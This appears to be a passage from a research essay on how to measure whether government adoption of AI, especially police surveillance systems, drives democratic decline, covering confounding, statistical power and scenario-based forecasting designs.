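Another problem with the index is that only 29 of its 117 indicators concern AI, while the other 88 measure the general health of democracy. It might therefore predict decline quite well simply because countries with weak institutions tend to get worse, which would show nothing about AI. It also leaves out the executive's own use of AI, which its developers consider important but found hard to measure, so it doesn't cover the loyal AI workforces in Forethought's scenarios.

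Measuring adoption and safeguards separately would be better than combining them into one score. A country with many police AI systems and strong courts may get the same combined score as one with few systems and weak courts, although the two would need different help. Separate measures would also let researchers check whether police AI does more damage where courts are weak.

### Separating AI's effect from the government's intentions

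Governments that plan to weaken democracy may be the most eager to buy surveillance AI. Suppose that 20 of 90 democracies have such a government. With or without AI, each of the 20 has a 15% chance of starting to decline in a given year, and each of the other 70 has a 1% chance. Sixteen of the 20 buy the AI, as do 21 of the 70.

| | Countries | Expected declines a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought AI | 37 | 2.61 | 7.1% |
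| Didn't buy AI | 53 | 1.09 | 2.1% |

In this example, decline begins more than three times as often among the buyers, even though AI has no effect. A forecast that wrongly attributed the decline to AI could still be accurate. *Explaining the Relationship between Internet and Democracy in Partly Free Countries* (2020) predicted democracy scores with 84% to 92% accuracy and found a strong link between online censorship and lower scores. But it could not establish whether censorship harmed democracy or governments censored more as they became less democratic.

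A first step would be to collect dated records of how agencies adopt AI systems. These should include the day an agency first used a system, since a contract may be signed years earlier or lead to nothing. They should also show what the agency used the system for, who could search its data, and when the agency expanded it or shut it down. Researchers could then check whether courts and the press were already weakening before the agency began using the system. If they were, the purchase was probably part of a decline that had already begun.

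Researchers also need comparison countries that resemble the adopters in everything except AI. One set of 21 such comparisons covered 50 declines led by incumbents, with each comparison isolating a different institutional factor. In these comparisons, lower polarisation consistently made the start of a decline less likely, while no single formal institution had a similar effect. Researchers could use the same approach to match countries on polarisation, the government's majority and its past treatment of the press, then compare those whose police had adopted AI with those whose police had not.

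Matching can't account for intentions that leave no trace. Researchers also need cases in which chance or an unrelated event decided who got the AI, much as the weather helped with the Chinese data on unrest. Suppose a losing bidder challenges several police contracts in court, and the judges delay some of them for two years on technical grounds. The delayed police forces would make a good comparison group because their governments wanted the same system. AI in hospitals and other public offices offers another check, as it did in the Chinese study. If it seems to damage press freedom as much as police AI does, the cause is probably the kind of government that buys a lot of AI.

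*Forecast-Necessary Causal Discovery for Nonlinear Political Panel Data* (2026) tests whether removing a supposed cause makes predictions of new data worse, and its flexible model was about 10% more accurate than the best simple one. Researchers could apply this test to records of governments' AI adoption. If the records didn't improve forecasts of institutional decline at all, a large effect of AI would be hard to believe. If they did, AI might be doing damage, or governments already planning a crackdown might be the ones buying it.

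### How long it would take to detect an effect

Institutional decline is rare enough that, even with perfect records, an effect of AI would take years to detect. Suppose that a decline begins in 4% of 90 democracies each year without AI, and that AI raises the rate to 6%. The average number of new declines would rise from 3.6 to 5.4 a year. A single year's count would be very weak evidence of this increase, because even without AI, five or more declines would begin in roughly three years out of ten.

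Over ten years, the expected number of declines is 36 without AI's effect and 54 with it. A researcher who already knew the 4% baseline would need to see about 48 declines to rule out chance by the usual 5% standard. If AI really had raised the rate to 6%, the total would reach 48 about 80% of the time, which is a common target for statistical power. The calculation assumes that countries decline independently and that 90 democracies remain at risk throughout, with recovered ones replacing those in decline.

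The table shows how long the test would take under other assumptions, with the same target of 80%.

| Assumption | Years needed |
|---|---|
| Original example | About 10 |
| AI doubles the rate, to 8% | About 3 |
| Declines spread between countries, doubling the variance of the total | About 19 |
| The dataset catches 70% of real declines and wrongly adds one in 2% of other cases | About 23 |
| Unknown baseline, so researchers compare 45 heavy users of AI with 45 light users | About 41 |

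The last assumption is the most realistic, because nobody knows how often democracies would have declined in the 2030s without AI. A moderate effect could therefore do damage for decades before the number of declines was enough to prove it. Finding no effect after five years would be weak evidence that AI was safe, though it would be evidence against a very large effect.

Researchers would get an answer sooner if they tracked more frequent events. Suppose that the government openly defies a court in 20% of democracies each year, and that AI raises this to 30%. The ratio is the same as before, but the comparison of 45 heavy users with 45 light users would take between six and seven years instead of 41. But defying a court is only a step towards decline, so researchers would also have to show that decline usually follows.

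### A forecast that varies both speed and safeguards

Two surveys each cover half of what a better forecast needs. LEAP asked its panel to assume different speeds of AI progress, without specifying anything about politics. Bright Line Watch asked its experts how they would rate American democracy in 2032 after different results in the 2028 presidential election. They expected ratings of 72 if a Democrat won, 67 if a Republican won without Trump's endorsement, and 49 if a Republican won with it. The 23-point range suggests that experts think politics matters a great deal, but because the survey didn't ask about AI, it can't show whether faster AI progress would widen or narrow that range.

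A combined forecast could cover 90 democracies from January 2027 to December 2028. Progress would count as fast if METR's time horizon doubled more than six times in those two years, which is faster than once every four months. Forecasters would need an agreed fallback in case METR's tasks became too easy for the best models. A country's safeguards would count as strong if at least two of these statements were true on the first day:

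- Police need a judge's approval to search bulk personal data with AI.
- The governing party can't replace the highest court's judges on its own.
- An independent body can inspect any AI system that the state uses.

Each forecaster would give a probability for every indicator under each of the four combinations of speed and safeguards. The indicators should be events that a stranger could check.

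| Event within two years | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The executive openly refuses to obey the highest court | Court records |
| The government removes a senior judge or election official before the end of a term | Official notices |
| Prosecutions of journalists rise by half from the previous two years | Court records and press groups |
| An official inquiry finds that police used AI to track lawful political activity | Audits and judgments |
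| A ministry lets AI take a decision that used to need an official's approval | Laws and internal rules |

Existing trackers could help settle disputes. International IDEA's analysts review thousands of documents a month for events affecting 29 aspects of democracy (*Democracy Tracker Methodology and User Guide*, 2026). Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) rates eight areas each quarter. For July to October 2026, it rated one area stable, five under pressure and two a serious concern. *How Autocratization Unfolds* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2025) studies the order in which institutions weakened in 63 past declines, which could help researchers choose indicators that change early.

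Countries with strong safeguards are more likely to hold a police inquiry and publish the result, so the event involving such an inquiry could make them look worse than countries where nobody investigates. Forecasters should probably score this event only where an independent body can inspect police systems.

A larger difficulty is that the speed of AI progress is the same for every country, so researchers can score only the forecasts for the speed that occurs. The invented forecasts below give the chance that the executive defies the highest court. One forecaster thinks speed and safeguards both matter, and the other thinks only safeguards do.

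| | Both matter | Only safeguards matter |
|---|---|---|
| Strong safeguards, slow AI | 4% | 8% |
| Strong safeguards, fast AI | 8% | 8% |
| Weak safeguards, slow AI | 20% | 40% |
| Weak safeguards, fast AI | 40% | 40% |

Suppose progress is fast and 12 of 30 countries with weak safeguards defy their courts. Both forecasters said 40%, so both have a mean squared error of 0.24, and the result is no evidence about which is right about speed. If progress is slow over the next two years and only six of the 30 defy their courts, the forecaster who thinks speed also matters scores 0.16 and the other 0.20. The test therefore has to run over several periods with different speeds. Something else might change at the same time as the speed of AI progress, so researchers should also compare countries that gained access to the same new models at different times.

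People who think the main danger is the replacement of human workers would also want to divide countries by how much of the work of police, soldiers and officials AI had taken over. That would double the number of combinations to eight and leave few countries in some of them. It would be simpler to record the level of replacement in every country from the start and check later whether it explains the forecasters' errors.

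Five indicators, four combinations and 90 countries make 1,800 probabilities, which is too many for most experts but easy for AI forecasting systems. For the Threat Index questions about 2027–2028, the median AI forecast correlated at 0.88 with the Metaculus forecast. Human experts could cover the countries they know best, and researchers could compare the two sets of forecasts. The first round could be scored in early 2029.
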